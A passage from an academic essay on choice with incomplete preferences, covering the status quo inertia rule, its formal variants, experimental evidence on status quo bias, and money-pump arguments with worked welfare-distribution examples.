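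Both (9.5, 7) and (8, 9) are better than the status quo under every admissible weighting, but (5, 13) isn't. None of the three alternatives is unanimously better than another. Bewley's assumptions allow either of the two improvements. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, formalizes this procedure and also leaves open the choice among options that are better than the status quo and have no better available alternative.

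Other economists add a second step. In *Rational choice with status quo bias* (2005), Masatlioglu and Ok set out to allow for a pull towards the status quo while keeping ordinary rational choice as a special case. They simplified and extended the approach in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013). In the 2013 model, a person with a status quo first eliminates every option that doesn't seem clearly acceptable from where they stand, then chooses the remaining option with the highest utility. Without a status quo, they skip the first step.

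In one version of the model, the person has a finite list of criteria. They first eliminate every option that is worse than the status quo on any criterion, then choose the remaining option with the highest sum across the criteria. If the two criteria in the example are the values at w = 1/3 and w = 2/3, their sum is total welfare, and a person with no status quo chooses (5, 13). Someone who starts at (10, 4) eliminates (5, 13) and chooses (8, 9), so the status quo can affect which alternative a person chooses even when they leave it. Someone who starts at (9.5, 7) stays there, because neither (8, 9) nor (5, 13) is at least as good on both criteria.

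Masatlioglu and Ok derive this model from conditions on choices rather than assuming the criteria. One condition is that if a person chooses an option over the status quo, it would be their only choice if it were the status quo. Another is that a bad enough status quo doesn't affect the choice. If the alternative is homelessness, a person choosing between jobs in Boston and San Diego should choose as if they had no status quo. Masatlioglu and Ok admit that this example makes the condition look more plausible. If the person already has a job in New York that they would happily give up for either offer, that job could still affect how they compare the two cities.

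In *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, Ortoleva (2008) builds a similar model for gambles with unknown probabilities. A person leaves the status quo only for a gamble whose expected utility is at least as high under every probability distribution in a set, and higher under at least one. In the simplest version, the person chooses among the gambles that pass this test using a single distribution from the interior of the set, which they also use when there is no status quo. In another version, they compare the passing gambles by their lowest expected utility over a smaller set inside the first. Ortoleva derives the set of distributions from an attachment to the status quo, whereas Bewley starts from incomplete preferences and adds inertia.

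He also finds that the kind of status quo affects people's caution. When it is a sure payoff, they become more inclined to choose sure payoffs. When it is uncertain, they sometimes choose another gamble over a sure payoff they would have preferred with no status quo, because only the new gamble beats the status quo under every distribution.

A second step gives a definite answer, but it needs its own justification. If equal weights are good enough to choose between (8, 9) and (9.5, 7), why not use them from the start and choose (5, 13)? The second step may be less risky, since every remaining option is already better than the status quo under every weighting. That would explain the order of the steps, but not why equal weights should settle the second one. The models don't provide a reason either, since they infer the second criterion from a person's choices. Someone who thinks that no argument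 narrows the range of weights should probably regard the second step as a convention for breaking deadlocks.

### Judging the status quo by its best case

So far, each comparison has used the same weighting for the status quo and for its rival. *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* drops this requirement. Under a twofold preference, an option is better than the status quo only if its lowest expected utility is above the status quo's highest:

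minimum of E_π(new option) over all π in C > maximum of E_π(status quo) over all π in D

C and D are sets of probability distributions that share at least one member, and they may be identical. A doctor who is more suspicious of a new treatment than of the established one could enlarge C and leave D unchanged, so that the new treatment has to pass under more distributions.

If we use welfare weights from 1/3 to 2/3 on both sides, the status quo (10, 4) is worth at most 8. The distribution (8, 9) passes the twofold test because it is worth at least 8⅓. But (9.5, 7) now fails, since it is worth only 7.83 at w = 1/3. Even (10, 5) fails because it is worth only 6⅔ at that weight, although it gives the second person an extra unit without taking anything from the first.

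How strict the test is depends on the status quo. If the status quo is an equal distribution such as (7, 7), its best and worst cases are the same, so the twofold test agrees with the ordinary inertia rule. The wider the gap between a status quo's best and worst cases across weightings, the harder that status quo is to replace.

The paper offers twofold preferences as a model of people who know roughly how an option may turn out but can't trace its results state by state. A physician, for example, may know from practice how a drug affects patients with common conditions without fully understanding the biology. Such limited knowledge could explain why people sometimes pass up an option that is better in every state, but it is a poor reason to reject (10, 5), since anyone who can list both people's welfare can see that nobody loses by moving from (10, 4). The twofold test, when applied to welfare,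 values the status quo at 8 by using the weights most favourable to it and the proposal at 6⅔ by using the weights least favourable to it, although no single weighting gives both values.

### Options that arrive one at a time

The alternatives often come in a sequence. In *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, Mu (2021) studies a person who goes through a list and compares each option with the one they currently hold. They switch if the new option is better and keep what they have if the two are incomparable. An earlier version, *Amendment Voting with Incomplete Preferences* (Mu 2019), describes the same procedure as a sequence of votes between the current status quo and each new candidate. Mu works out which patterns of choice the procedure can produce and which preferences could explain them.

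The order of the list can change the result, even when the options and weights stay the same. If the status quo is again (10, 4) and (8, 9) comes up first, (8, 9) becomes the new status quo because it is unanimously better. When (9.5, 7) then comes up, the first person would gain 1.5 and the second would lose 2. The two distributions are unranked, so (8, 9) stays. If (9.5, 7) comes up first instead, it replaces (10, 4), and (8, 9) then does not replace it.

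The order of the options only partly determines which one the person ends up with. With a fixed range of weights, being unanimously better is transitive, so the final option is undominated. If an earlier option were unanimously better than the final one, it would also have been unanimously better than whatever the person held when it came up, and they would have switched to it. The final option is also either the original status quo or unanimously better than it, so a person who starts with (10, 4) can't end up with (5, 13) in any order. But any undominated improvement can be the final option if it comes first, because the person won't switch from it to anything later in the list.

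The possible results are therefore the same ones that Gerasimou's procedure leaves open, and the order of the list determines which one occurs. Whoever sets the order can choose among these results. In the example, an official who favours the second person puts (8, 9) first, and one who favours the first person puts (9.5, 7) first. Comparing all the options with (10, 4) before choosing any would remove this advantage, but a second criterion would then have to pick between the remaining options.

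### When the status quo is no longer available

Bossert and Suzumura (2007) note that the current holder is a natural choice of status quo at each stage, provided that it is still feasible. If a subsidy runs out of money, or the factory that kept the first person at 10 burns down, there is nothing for the inertia rule to keep. In Bewley's surprise version, a person can carry on with the old plan only if its actions are still available. Otherwise, Bewley requires only that the person choose something undominated.

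In the models with a second step, the second criterion then determines the choice. Suppose (10, 4) disappears and the other three distributions remain. A person who ranks by total welfare now chooses (5, 13), even though they would have chosen (8, 9) while (10, 4) was available. They would not have chosen (10, 4) itself, but its presence eliminated (5, 13). Without it, the first person ends up with 5 instead of 8.

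One could prevent this by keeping (10, 4) as a benchmark even though nobody can choose it. It would still eliminate (5, 13) and leave the two improvements. But if the only remaining options were (7, 9) and (5, 13), neither would pass, and keeping (10, 4) would no longer be possible. One could instead treat the closest remaining option as the new status quo, but that requires a measure of closeness, which the admissible weightings don't provide. A third approach is to use whatever will happen if nobody acts. This gives an answer in most cases, though it may be a distribution that nobody planned and that has never existed.

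Gerasimou distinguishes two situations that are easy to confuse. Someone who holds one insurance policy and is offered another can keep the first, so their status quo is one of the options. Someone with no insurance who can't decide between two policies also stays as they are, but only because they have put off choosing. In the second situation, he proposes choosing an undominated option that is better than at least one other available option. If there is no such option, one version of his model allows any choice, and in another the person chooses nothing.

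None of (9.5, 7), (8, 9) and (5, 13) is better than another, so if these are the only options, the first version allows all three and the second recommends putting off the choice. If someone then proposes (7.5, 8.5), which is worse for both people than (8, 9) but unranked against the other two, (8, 9) becomes the only acceptable choice under either version, because it alone is better than another option. Gerasimou designed the model partly to explain this effect, which psychologists have found in consumers' choices. The model is hard to accept as advice about welfare, since anyone could settle the matter by adding a proposal that nobody wants. Putting off the choice also may not be possible, because once (10, 4) has gone, something will take its place whether or not anyone decides.

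## Do people behave this way?

People tend to keep what they have. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested this with a questionnaire that 486 students at Boston University and Harvard filled in during class, without pay. In one question, the student has inherited money from a great-uncle and can put it into a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Other versions offer the same four options, but much of the inheritance is already in one of them, and moving it would cost next to nothing in tax and fees.

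Six questions of this kind, each with two, three or four options, gave 66 comparisons. In 46 of them, students chose an option most often when it was the status quo, less often when there was no status quo, and least often when something else was the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled the answers and fitted two lines:

share choosing an option when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × neutral share

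share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83 × neutral share

The neutral share is the share who choose the option when there is no status quo. An option with a neutral share of 50% gets about 59% as the status quo, and one with a neutral share of 25% gets about 38%. The same figures would result if 17% of students kept the status quo whatever it was and everyone else ignored it. The 17% could be people who were unable to rank the options, but they could also have skimmed the question or imagined some drawback to changing.

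Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions online with two groups of just over 300 Americans. They calculated that the original study was too small to measure the effect reliably for many options. The effect appeared again for investments, academic job offers and the division of a road-safety budget, but hardly at all for the colour of a new car.

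Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real decisions. Harvard employees could change their health plan every year, but in most years fewer than 4% did. Among those aged 32 to 41, 33% of people who had enrolled before 1980 were in the long-established Blue Cross plan in 1986, compared with 12% of recent enrollees. Some of that gap may reflect a sensible wish to keep the same doctor. Retirement savings give clearer evidence. University teachers could change how they split future contributions between two funds at no cost, but only 28% of those surveyed had ever done so, though the average member had belonged for twelve years.

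### Telling the explanations apart

The inertia rule applies when a person can't rank the status quo against an alternative. Other explanations don't need unranked options at all. Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain, so that whatever a person would give up looms larger than what they would get. People may also expect to regret a bad result more if they caused it by acting than if they left things alone. Or they may not have noticed that they had a choice, or the change may be more trouble than it is worth. Each explanation leads one to expect something different:

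| Reason for keeping the status quo | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The options are unranked | The person is unsure even when there is no status quo, and keeps the status quo mainly in those cases |
| Loss aversion | The person ranks the options consistently when they own neither, but keeps whichever one they are given |
| Regret | The pull weakens if the person will never learn how the other option turned out |
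| Inattention | The pull weakens if the person has to make an active choice |
| Switching costs | The pull weakens if switching is free and takes no effort |

The small-improvement test does little to show whether people behave this way. Someone who refuses a swap, and still refuses it when offered an extra dollar, is not indifferent, but loss aversion or a two-dollar switching cost could also explain both refusals.

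The questionnaire is some evidence against inattention and switching costs as explanations, because students had to tick an answer and the investment question ruled out significant costs. But people can imagine costs that a story doesn't mention. Xiao and colleagues suggest that someone who imagines changing colleges may think of moving house and losing friends, whereas changing the colour of a car on order takes one call to the dealer. That would explain why the effect nearly vanished for cars. But most people can probably rank four colours, so we would also expect this result if inertia depends on the options being unranked.

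The Harvard records contain similar evidence. When a cheaper version of the Blue Cross plan appeared, 466 employees, about 5% of everyone enrolled, switched to it from the standard version in a single year. Apart from moves between the two Blue Cross plans, no plan gained or lost more than 60 people in any of the three years studied. The 466 who switched were evidently paying attention. The new version was easy to compare with the old one because it kept the free choice of doctor and had a lower premium and a higher deductible. Comparing Blue Cross with several unfamiliar plans was much harder. This pattern fits the inertia rule, but it also fits people avoiding the effort of a hard comparison.

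### Bets on a stranger's age

Bewley thought that experiments might confirm two parts of his theory, inertia and the reluctance to bet on uncertain events. Daniel Ellsberg's experiments of the early 1960s seemed to show that people dislike vague probabilities, but they could neither confirm nor contradict Bewley's theory, because it does not predict which of Ellsberg's options people will choose.

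He proposed showing people a photograph of someone whose age they didn't know but the experimenter could verify. They would then be offered a series of bets on the age, each in exchange for the last one they had accepted. The series would not depend on their choices, and the experimenter would tell them so. Only the bet they held at the end would pay out. Some payoffs would have to be negative, so the experimenter might need to pay people a fixed fee to take part. The stakes would be big enough to interest them but small enough for utility to be linear in money.

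Suppose the first bet wins $3 if the person in the photograph is over 40 and loses $1 otherwise. Someone who follows the loose version of inertia accepts it only if every probability they find admissible is above 1/4. The second bet reverses the payoffs, and they trade the first bet for the second only if every admissible probability is below 1/2. Someone whose range runs from 0.3 to 0.45 could do both. But if this person later trades the second bet for one that wins $2.90 if the age is over 40 and loses $1 otherwise, every admissible probability would also have to be above 0.506. No range meets all three conditions, so the theory would have failed for this person.

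The strict version of inertia, which applies only to surprises, is harder to test. The later bets in the series would come as no surprise, so the theory would require only that each chosen bet be better than no bet. Bewley thought that subjects would behave much like people who follow the worst-case rule. He found it hard to imagine how an experimenter could change someone's starting position by creating true surprise. The alternative was to find people whose starting positions already differed. An experimenter could offer small insurance contracts against an event such as job loss, and see whether people at risk would pay as much for cover as others would charge to provide it. He expected any such experiment to be "fraught with ambiguities". One ambiguity is that a seller may suspect that the buyer knows more about the buyer's own job.

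### Looking for unranked options

Later experimenters mostly left out the status quo and asked whether people have incomplete preferences. In a 2006 working paper, Danan and Ziegelmeyer let people postpone a choice between a gamble and a sure amount until a later session. They found that people did so even at a small cost, and took this as a sign of true indecision. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this conclusion also assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a wish to keep one's options open. Someone with complete preferences might also pay to wait, for example if they expected their tastes to change.

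Cettolin and Riedl offered 55 participants at Maastricht University bets on two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. Participants knew the mix in the first urn, which went from all red to all black in 21 steps, but not the mix in the second, which stayed the same. At each step, they could bet on either urn for a prize of €15 or tick "I am indifferent", in which case a fair random device picked the urn. Someone who has a single probability for the second urn, or who follows the worst-case rule, should tick that box at most once, at the step where the two urns are equally good. Someone with a range of probabilities from 0.33 to 0.47 can't rank the urns when the chance of winning with the first is 0.35, 0.40 or 0.45, and may tick the box three times.

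After excluding people who had made plainly bad choices at the first or last step, Cettolin and Riedl had 35 participants left. Of these, 48% ticked the box at least twice, most of them at consecutive steps. To test whether people were just careless when the options were close, Cettolin and Riedl repeated the experiment with different participants, replacing the unknown urn with a sure €7.50. Only 10% ticked the box more than once. A third experiment used the unknown urn again, but with a prize of €20, which should push the unranked steps towards better odds on the first urn. Significantly more people did tick the box at 55% and 60%. The average number of ticks also rose from 2.1 to 2.6, as the theory predicts, but a difference of that size could be chance in groups this small.

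People may also leave the choice to chance because tossing a coin between a known and an unknown urn dilutes the uncertainty, which some may like even if they can rank the urns. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, therefore describe the pattern as inconsistent with complete preferences and certainty independence together. Certainty independence, the weakened mixing assumption behind the worst-case rule, implies that the coin toss can't be better than both urns. Without it, complete preferences could produce the same choices.

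*Difficult Decisions* sets bounds on what people with very general kinds of complete preferences could choose. It finds that choices that don't fit a single probability usually fall outside those bounds too. The people who make these choices also tend to randomise on purpose, which suggests that a preference for randomising may often be a response to indecision.

A more direct approach is to let people say they don't know. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people online to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each of 50 pairs, people could rank either gamble higher, rank them the same, or say they didn't know. To encourage honesty, Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences from their answers, excluding "don't know", and paid out a gamble they predicted the person would like.

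In this experiment, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but such answers made up only about 3% of the total. People took longest over these answers and gave them for gambles that were relatively far apart, so the answers were not just another way of reporting a tie. In a more complex version of the task, 76% of people said at least once that they didn't know.

Nielsen and Rigotti also had the same people go through the pairs without the last two answer options. Between the two rounds, 95% of them reversed at least one preference, which Nielsen and Rigotti count as indirect evidence of incompleteness. But occasional random slips could produce a similar figure, since someone with a 6% chance of slipping on each of 50 questions would have about a 95% chance of at least one reversal. The reversals were concentrated on the pairs where other people said they didn't know, which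 is more informative.

The two sets of experiments disagree about where incompleteness comes from. The Maastricht results support Bewley's view that it comes from unknown probabilities, because most of the repeated ticks disappeared when the unknown urn was removed. But when Nielsen and Rigotti told people the probability of the event, just as many said at least once that they didn't know. Among people who were certain of their own estimate, 36% gave that answer at least once, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people are mainly unsure how much risk they want to take. The tasks may explain the difference, since choosing between a sure €7.50 and a simple chance of €15 is about the easiest comparison of this kind. If Nielsen and Rigotti are right, Bewley's explanation is too narrow, but their result is more encouraging for the welfare version of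 the rule, where the doubt is also about values.

These experiments test only half of Bewley's theory. The box in Maastricht was neither a default nor a status quo, and the people comparing word-of-the-day gambles owned neither gamble. To test the other half, an experimenter could find pairs of options that a person can't rank, give them one option from each pair, and see whether they keep it more often than an option from a pair they can rank.

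### Fixed preferences or changing ones?

Suppose someone would pay at most $40 for a concert ticket but, if they owned it, would want at least $80 to sell it. Behavioural economists usually explain this by letting preferences depend on what a person owns. On this account, the ticket is worth $40 to the non-owner and $80 to the owner, because the owner sees selling as a loss. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, proposes that the person's preferences are incomplete and don't change with ownership. The person accepts any value from $40 to $80 for the ticket, and trades only when the trade is better at every value in that range.

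Mandler mainly objects that the behavioural account turns one person into several. Many claims about preferences then become impossible to test, and nobody can say whether a decision made the person better off. If the ticket's owner sells it for $60, they lose $20 by their valuation as an owner and gain $20 by their valuation as a non-owner. With a fixed range of valuations, a sale at $90 makes the person better off, and a sale at $60 cannot be ranked against keeping the ticket. Mandler adds that keeping the status quo is then consistent with self-interest, so there is no reason to expect people to grow out of it.

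The case for loss aversion is that it explains why people keep what they have without a separate assumption. Incomplete preferences alone would let the ticket's owner either sell at $60 or keep the ticket. Psychologists also use loss aversion to explain why people avoid risks when a choice looks like a gain and take them when the same choice looks like a loss. It applies to simple goods, too, where it is hard to see why the owner would be unsure. If people say they don't know in only 3% of simple comparisons, unranked options may be too rare for Mandler's explanation to account for an effect as large as 17%, although choosing between jobs or investments is harder than choosing between two small gambles.

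Students' reactions to the 1988 questionnaire don't fit a deliberate rule very well either. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser explained the results to them, most readily accepted the general pattern but were a little sceptical that they had followed it themselves. Someone who knowingly stays put because they can't rank the options would presumably remember doing so.

Loss aversion doesn't obviously explain why people would be unable to rank two gambles when they own neither. Loss aversion and incomplete preferences probably both play a role, with incompleteness mattering more when the options are hard to compare. Mandler's argument about measuring welfare doesn't depend on whether this is right. It shows what economists would gain if preferences were fixed and incomplete, but isn't evidence that they are.

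### Choosing for other people

Most of this evidence concerns people's own money, jobs or goods. One of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions is closer to the welfare problem. Students played a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and the surrounding farmers during a drought. They learned how much each side needed and that the previous commissioner had given the town 100,000, 200,000 or 300,000 acre-feet in an earlier drought, depending on the version.

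Students gave the town 153,000 on average when it had previously received 100,000, and 200,000 when it had previously received 300,000. So the farmers' share depended on a number that had nothing to do with their needs. But only 21% of students kept the old division when the town had received 100,000, and only 6% when it had received 300,000. Most moved part of the way towards a middle figure. The inertia rule allows this if the old division was so lopsided that some change was better under every weighting they accepted. A simpler explanation is that they took the earlier figure as a hint about what was workable.

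People may also want more justification for a proposed rule than for an existing one. Blanchar, Eidelman and Allen (2024), in *Social change requires more justification than maintaining the status quo*, asked 137 American undergraduates about a requirement to take either 32 or 38 credit hours in their main subject. Some read that 32 was the current rule and 38 the proposed one, and others read the reverse. On a nine-point scale of how much justification a rule needed, the students averaged 6.4 for the proposed rule and 5.3 for the existing one, even though, on average, they didn't rate the existing rule as better.

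This is the closest of these results to the inertia rule, which also sets a higher bar for change without claiming that the status quo is superior. But students who favoured the existing rule tended to set the bar higher, so liking it probably played some part. The students were also told that the change would not affect current students, and the question didn't involve a conflict between groups' interests. They may have wanted stronger reasons because the proposed rule was unfamiliar, not because they were unsure how to weigh one person's welfare against another's.

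## Does the rule prevent exploitation?

In a money pump, a person makes a series of voluntary choices and ends up with something worse than they started with. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) retells the standard example from 1955, in which a dean lets a new professor swap one contract for another at $20 a time. After three swaps, the professor has the original contract back and $60 less. The professor agrees to each swap because their preferences are cyclic. Someone who uses a range of weights can suffer the same kind of loss without having cyclic preferences.

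A chooser who accepts weights from 1/3 to 2/3 and feels free to pick any undominated option starts at (10, 4). Someone offers to swap this for (7, 9) and, after the chooser accepts, offers to swap that for (9.9, 3.9).

| Distribution | Value at w = 1/3 | Value at w = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 4), the start | 6 | 8 |
| (7, 9), the first offer | 8.33 | 7.67 |
| (9.9, 3.9), the second offer | 5.9 | 7.9 |

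The first move is better at w = 1/3 and worse at w = 2/3, so the chooser may accept it. The second is worse at w = 1/3 and better at w = 2/3, so the chooser may accept it too. Both people now have 0.1 less than at the start. The next round can go from (9.9, 3.9) to (6.9, 8.9) and then to (9.8, 3.8). After ten such rounds, the two people are at (9, 3).

The inertia rule stops this exploitation at the first offer, because at w = 2/3 that offer is worse than what the chooser already has. A chooser who started at (7, 9) would also turn down (9.9, 3.9), because accepting it would lower the value from 8⅓ to 5.9 at w = 1/3.

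Bales and colleagues describe a money pump in which the person pays at a step where they have a clear preference. The person swaps A for B, though neither is better, pays ten cents to exchange B for an improved version of B, and then swaps the improved B for A. Paying for the improvement is reasonable in itself, but the two free swaps leave the person with A again and ten cents less. The inertia rule blocks both of those swaps.

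### Why accepted moves can't lead back

The result holds for any number of people and any set of admissible weightings. Write V_w(x) for the value of distribution x under weighting w, and suppose a chooser who follows the inertia rule starts at x₀ and accepts moves to x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ. They accept a move only if it raises the value under every admissible weighting, so for every such w

V_w(x₀) < V_w(x₁) < … < V_w(xₙ).

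The last distribution, xₙ, is unanimously better than the first, x₀, so the two can't be the same. Nor can xₙ leave some people worse off and nobody better off, because weights are never negative and its value would then be no higher than V_w(x₀). The chooser doesn't have to foresee later offers or remember earlier ones for this to hold.

This doesn't protect the chooser against a poor bargain. Someone who arranges the move from (10, 4) to (8, 9) could charge each person just under a third of a unit, and the chooser would still accept, because the move raises the value by a third of a unit at w = 2/3 and by more at every lower w. It also doesn't protect each person separately. From (10, 4), a chooser would accept (8, 9), then (6, 13.5), (4, 18), (2, 22.5) and (0, 27), because the second person always gains more than twice what the first loses. The value rises at each step under every admissible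 weighting, but the first person ends with nothing and may well call this exploitation.

Bewley made the same argument in words for options that arrive by surprise. Each accepted option becomes the new starting point, so a series of choices can't form a cycle. He gave a different reason for options that people expect. Some of those choices might look intransitive, but the person is following an undominated plan, which rules out a money pump. In the two-person example, anyone who knows that both offers are coming can see that accepting both is worse at every weight than refusing both. This protection works only if the chooser carries out the plan.

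He also limited his claim to choices that people actually carry out, and said that hypothetical choices could be highly intransitive. Suppose we ask an inert chooser what they would do in three separate situations. Starting from (10, 4), they would turn down (7, 9). Starting from (7, 9), they would turn down (10.1, 4.1), because the second person's loss of 4.9 is more than 1.5 times the first person's gain of 3.1. Starting from (10, 4), they would accept (10.1, 4.1), which is better for both people. An economist who treats each choice as a preference will find a cycle, but nobody can make money from it because two of the three choices are refusals.

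Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, argued that intransitive choices like these can be rational, and he restates the argument in a chapter of *The Rationality of Choice* (2025). The argument depends on what "preference" means. Preferences can be incomplete if they are a person's judgements about their own welfare, and intransitive if they are whatever the person chooses. In either case, he argues, people can protect themselves by following the inertia rule. This seems right, but it shows only that intransitive choices needn't do harm when the person makes them in this way.

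### Four ways to lose anyway

The proof assumes that the chooser can always refuse. Suppose (10, 4) depends on a supply contract that has run out. The supplier will renew it on terms that lead to (9.9, 3.9), and if the chooser refuses, the two people will fall to (5, 2). The chooser accepts, since (9.9, 3.9) is better than (5, 2) at every weight, and next year the supplier asks for a little more. A chooser with a single exact weight would accept too, so the range of weights doesn't cause this loss, but the inertia rule doesn't prevent it.

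For the rule to prevent exploitation, refusing must also do no harm. Suppose every proposal requires a public hearing, which leaves each person 0.1 worse off whether or not the proposal passes. Someone proposes a change in which the first person loses 3 and the second gains 5, and proposes it again after every refusal. An inert chooser who considers each hearing separately keeps refusing, and after ten hearings the two people have gone from (10, 4) to (9, 3). Accepting at the first hearing would have left them at (6.9, 8.9), which is better than (9, 3) at every admissible weight. A chooser who foresaw all ten hearings could count their total harm against refusing, and would accept at once.

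The third assumption is that the weights stay fixed. Suppose a government that accepts weights from 1/3 to 3/5 is at (10, 4). It moves to (7, 9), which is better at every weight in that range. A new government accepts only weights from 0.65 to 0.8, and it moves to (9.9, 3.9), which is better than (7, 9) at every weight in its range. Both governments have followed the rule, but both people are worse off than at the start. Even a large shift in the weights can't create a pump if at least one weighting stays admissible throughout, because every accepted move then raises the value under that weighting. For example, if the second government had accepted weights from 0.6 to 0.8, it would have rejected (9.9, 3.9), which lowers the value from 7.8 to 7.5 at w = 0.6.

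The direction of the shift also matters. In the theories that Mandler rejects, the concert ticket is worth $40 to a person before they own it and $80 afterwards. That change doesn't expose them to a money pump, because they never buy high and sell low. But someone who values the ticket at $80 before buying it and $40 afterwards might buy it for $79, sell it for $41 and lose $38 each time.

Finally, the rule prevents exploitation only if nobody else can move the status quo. Suppose an official can change the default by temporary order. The first order replaces (10, 4) with (7, 9), and the official asks the chooser whether to go back. The chooser declines, because going back would lower the value from 8⅓ to 6 at w = 1/3. A second order replaces (7, 9) with (9.9, 3.9). The chooser again declines to go back, because returning to (7, 9) would lower the value from 7.9 to 7⅔ at w = 2/3. The chooser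 now has (9.9, 3.9), which is worse than (10, 4) on both dimensions, without having accepted a single move. The scheme fails only if someone offers (10, 4) again, since the chooser would accept it.

An adversary who sets the default before making an offer can also steer the chooser towards a particular result. From (10, 4), an inert chooser turns down (5, 13.1), because the first person would lose 5 and the second would gain only 9.1. If the adversary first makes (7, 9) the default, the loss is only 2 and the gain is 4.1, so the chooser accepts. The first person has then lost half their welfare, which the rule would have prevented if the adversary had proposed the whole change at once.

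The chooser could detect both tricks by comparing each offer with the last distribution they themselves accepted. They could undo the tricks only if they could still go back, and they would have to remember that distribution, which the ordinary rule doesn't require. Vulnerability to these tricks is probably the most serious of the four weaknesses for a government, since whoever drafts the budget or the bill often sets the default too.

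### Protection without a status quo

The Caprice Rule, proposed by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, gives no special place to the status quo. It bars any option worse than one the chooser has already turned down. Starting from (10, 4), the chooser may take (7, 9) or leave it. If they take it, they have turned down (10, 4), so they may no longer choose (9.9, 3.9), which is worse than (10, 4) under every admissible weighting. In the same way, the rule blocks every pump that relies on the chooser's own choices, because a chooser who has left the starting point may not choose anything worse than it.

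*Why Not Subagents*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, describes an agent that has several utility functions and turns down a trade if any of them ranks the new option lower. This is essentially the inertia rule with utility functions in place of weights. Thornley objected in a comment that the essay considers only this way of choosing with incomplete preferences, and that an agent who chooses like this, one trade at a time, can miss a gain, which is a different fault from being exploited. In *The Shutdown Problem*, he says a lack of preference means that an agent would sometimes choose one option and sometimes the other. He contrasts this with the definition on which the agent sticks with whichever option it already has.

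It is also possible to avoid pumps by picking one weight arbitrarily and using it every time. *Choices without preferences* (2025) calls policies of this kind coherently arbitrary, and argues that both they and conservative policies can put incomplete preferences into practice. With equal weights, (10, 4) is worth 7, (7, 9) is worth 8 and (9.9, 3.9) is worth 6.9, so the chooser moves to (7, 9) and stays there. The policies permit different choices:

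| Situation | Inertia rule | Caprice Rule | Equal weights every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At (10, 4), offered (7, 9) | keep | either | switch |
| At (7, 9) after turning down (10, 4), offered (9.9, 3.9) | keep | keep | keep |
| At (7, 9) after turning down (10, 4), offered (10, 4) again | keep | either | keep |
| At (7, 9) from the start, offered (9.9, 3.9) | keep | either | keep |

The third row shows that the Caprice Rule lets a chooser switch between (10, 4) and (7, 9) indefinitely, because neither is worse than the other. If each switch loses them something, the rule soon stops them, because (10, 4) minus that loss is worse than the (10, 4) they turned down.

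The policies also require different amounts of memory. An inert chooser needs to know only what they have now, and someone who always uses equal weights needs to know only the weights. A chooser following the Caprice Rule must remember the options they have turned down, except any that are worse than another rejected option. A person can probably manage this for a few trades. A new government may not know everything its predecessors rejected, and may not feel bound by those decisions, but it can look up the current law.

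The list does help when there is no status quo. Suppose the chooser must go through one of two doors. Behind the first is a choice between (10, 4) and (6.9, 8.9), and behind the second is a choice between (7, 9) and (9.9, 3.9). Gustafsson discusses a problem of this form, in which the chooser may, whichever door they take, end up with something worse than they could have had through the other. The inertia rule doesn't help here, because the chooser has nothing to keep. A follower of the Caprice Rule who goes through the first door and counts everything behind the second as turned down can't choose (6.9, 8.9), because (7, 9) is better, so they take (10, 4).

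### Would being exploited show irrationality?

Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational preferences must be complete. He requires the chooser to know every offer in advance, since losing to someone who knows more needn't be irrational. He accepts that a pump like the one from (10, 4) to (7, 9) to (9.9, 3.9) is weak, because the chooser may refuse to trade again at (7, 9). The exploiter has then swapped (7, 9) for (10, 4) and made nothing. Gustafsson calls such a pump non-forcing. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Sami Petersen counts an agent as unexploitable if it is immune to all forcing pumps.

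A non-forcing pump can still cause losses over time. Eric Danan's *Randomization vs. selection* examines whether to randomise or select when one has no preference, and the choice matters here. Suppose the chooser tosses a fair coin whenever two options are unranked. On average, they take two offers to leave (10, 4) and another two to move from there to (9.9, 3.9). Each person therefore loses 0.1 for every four offers, or about 1 unit over forty offers. A chooser who selects by a fixed weight loses nothing.

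It is unclear which choice was the mistake. The move to (7, 9) is right at w = 1/3, and the move to (9.9, 3.9) is right at w = 2/3, but no admissible weight favors ending at (9.9, 3.9) over (10, 4). Wlodek Rabinowicz suggests that in such cases the series of choices is irrational even though neither choice is. Gustafsson replies that people never choose a whole series at once, so a ban on the series could guide them only by making some particular choice wrong.

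He thinks the mistake is the first choice. Once the chooser has (7, 9), he argues, (10, 4) is gone, and having turned it down is a sunk cost that shouldn't affect what they do next. This argument also counts against the Caprice Rule. When making the first choice, though, they could see that accepting (7, 9) might lead to something worse than (10, 4) and couldn't lead to anything better. In an earlier paper, *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), he treated the first choice as a mistake only if the second one turned out badly. He gave this up because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on what happens later. His advice to refuse (7, 9) agrees with the inertia rule, but it applies only when the chooser knows that the second offer is coming.

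Gustafsson then uses this kind of caution to build a pump that he thinks is forcing. In our numbers, the chooser has (10, 4) and knows that four offers will come in this order: (9.9, 3.9), (9.8, 3.8), (7, 9) and (6.9, 8.9). Accepting any of them ends the series, and refusing all four leaves the chooser at (10, 4). He works backwards:

1. At the last offer, (6.9, 8.9) and (10, 4) are unranked, so the chooser might take either.
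2. At the third, refusing (7, 9) might therefore lead to (6.9, 8.9), which is worse, and can't lead to anything better. A cautious chooser accepts (7, 9).
3. At the second, the choice is in effect between (9.8, 3.8) and (7, 9), which are unranked, so the chooser might take either.
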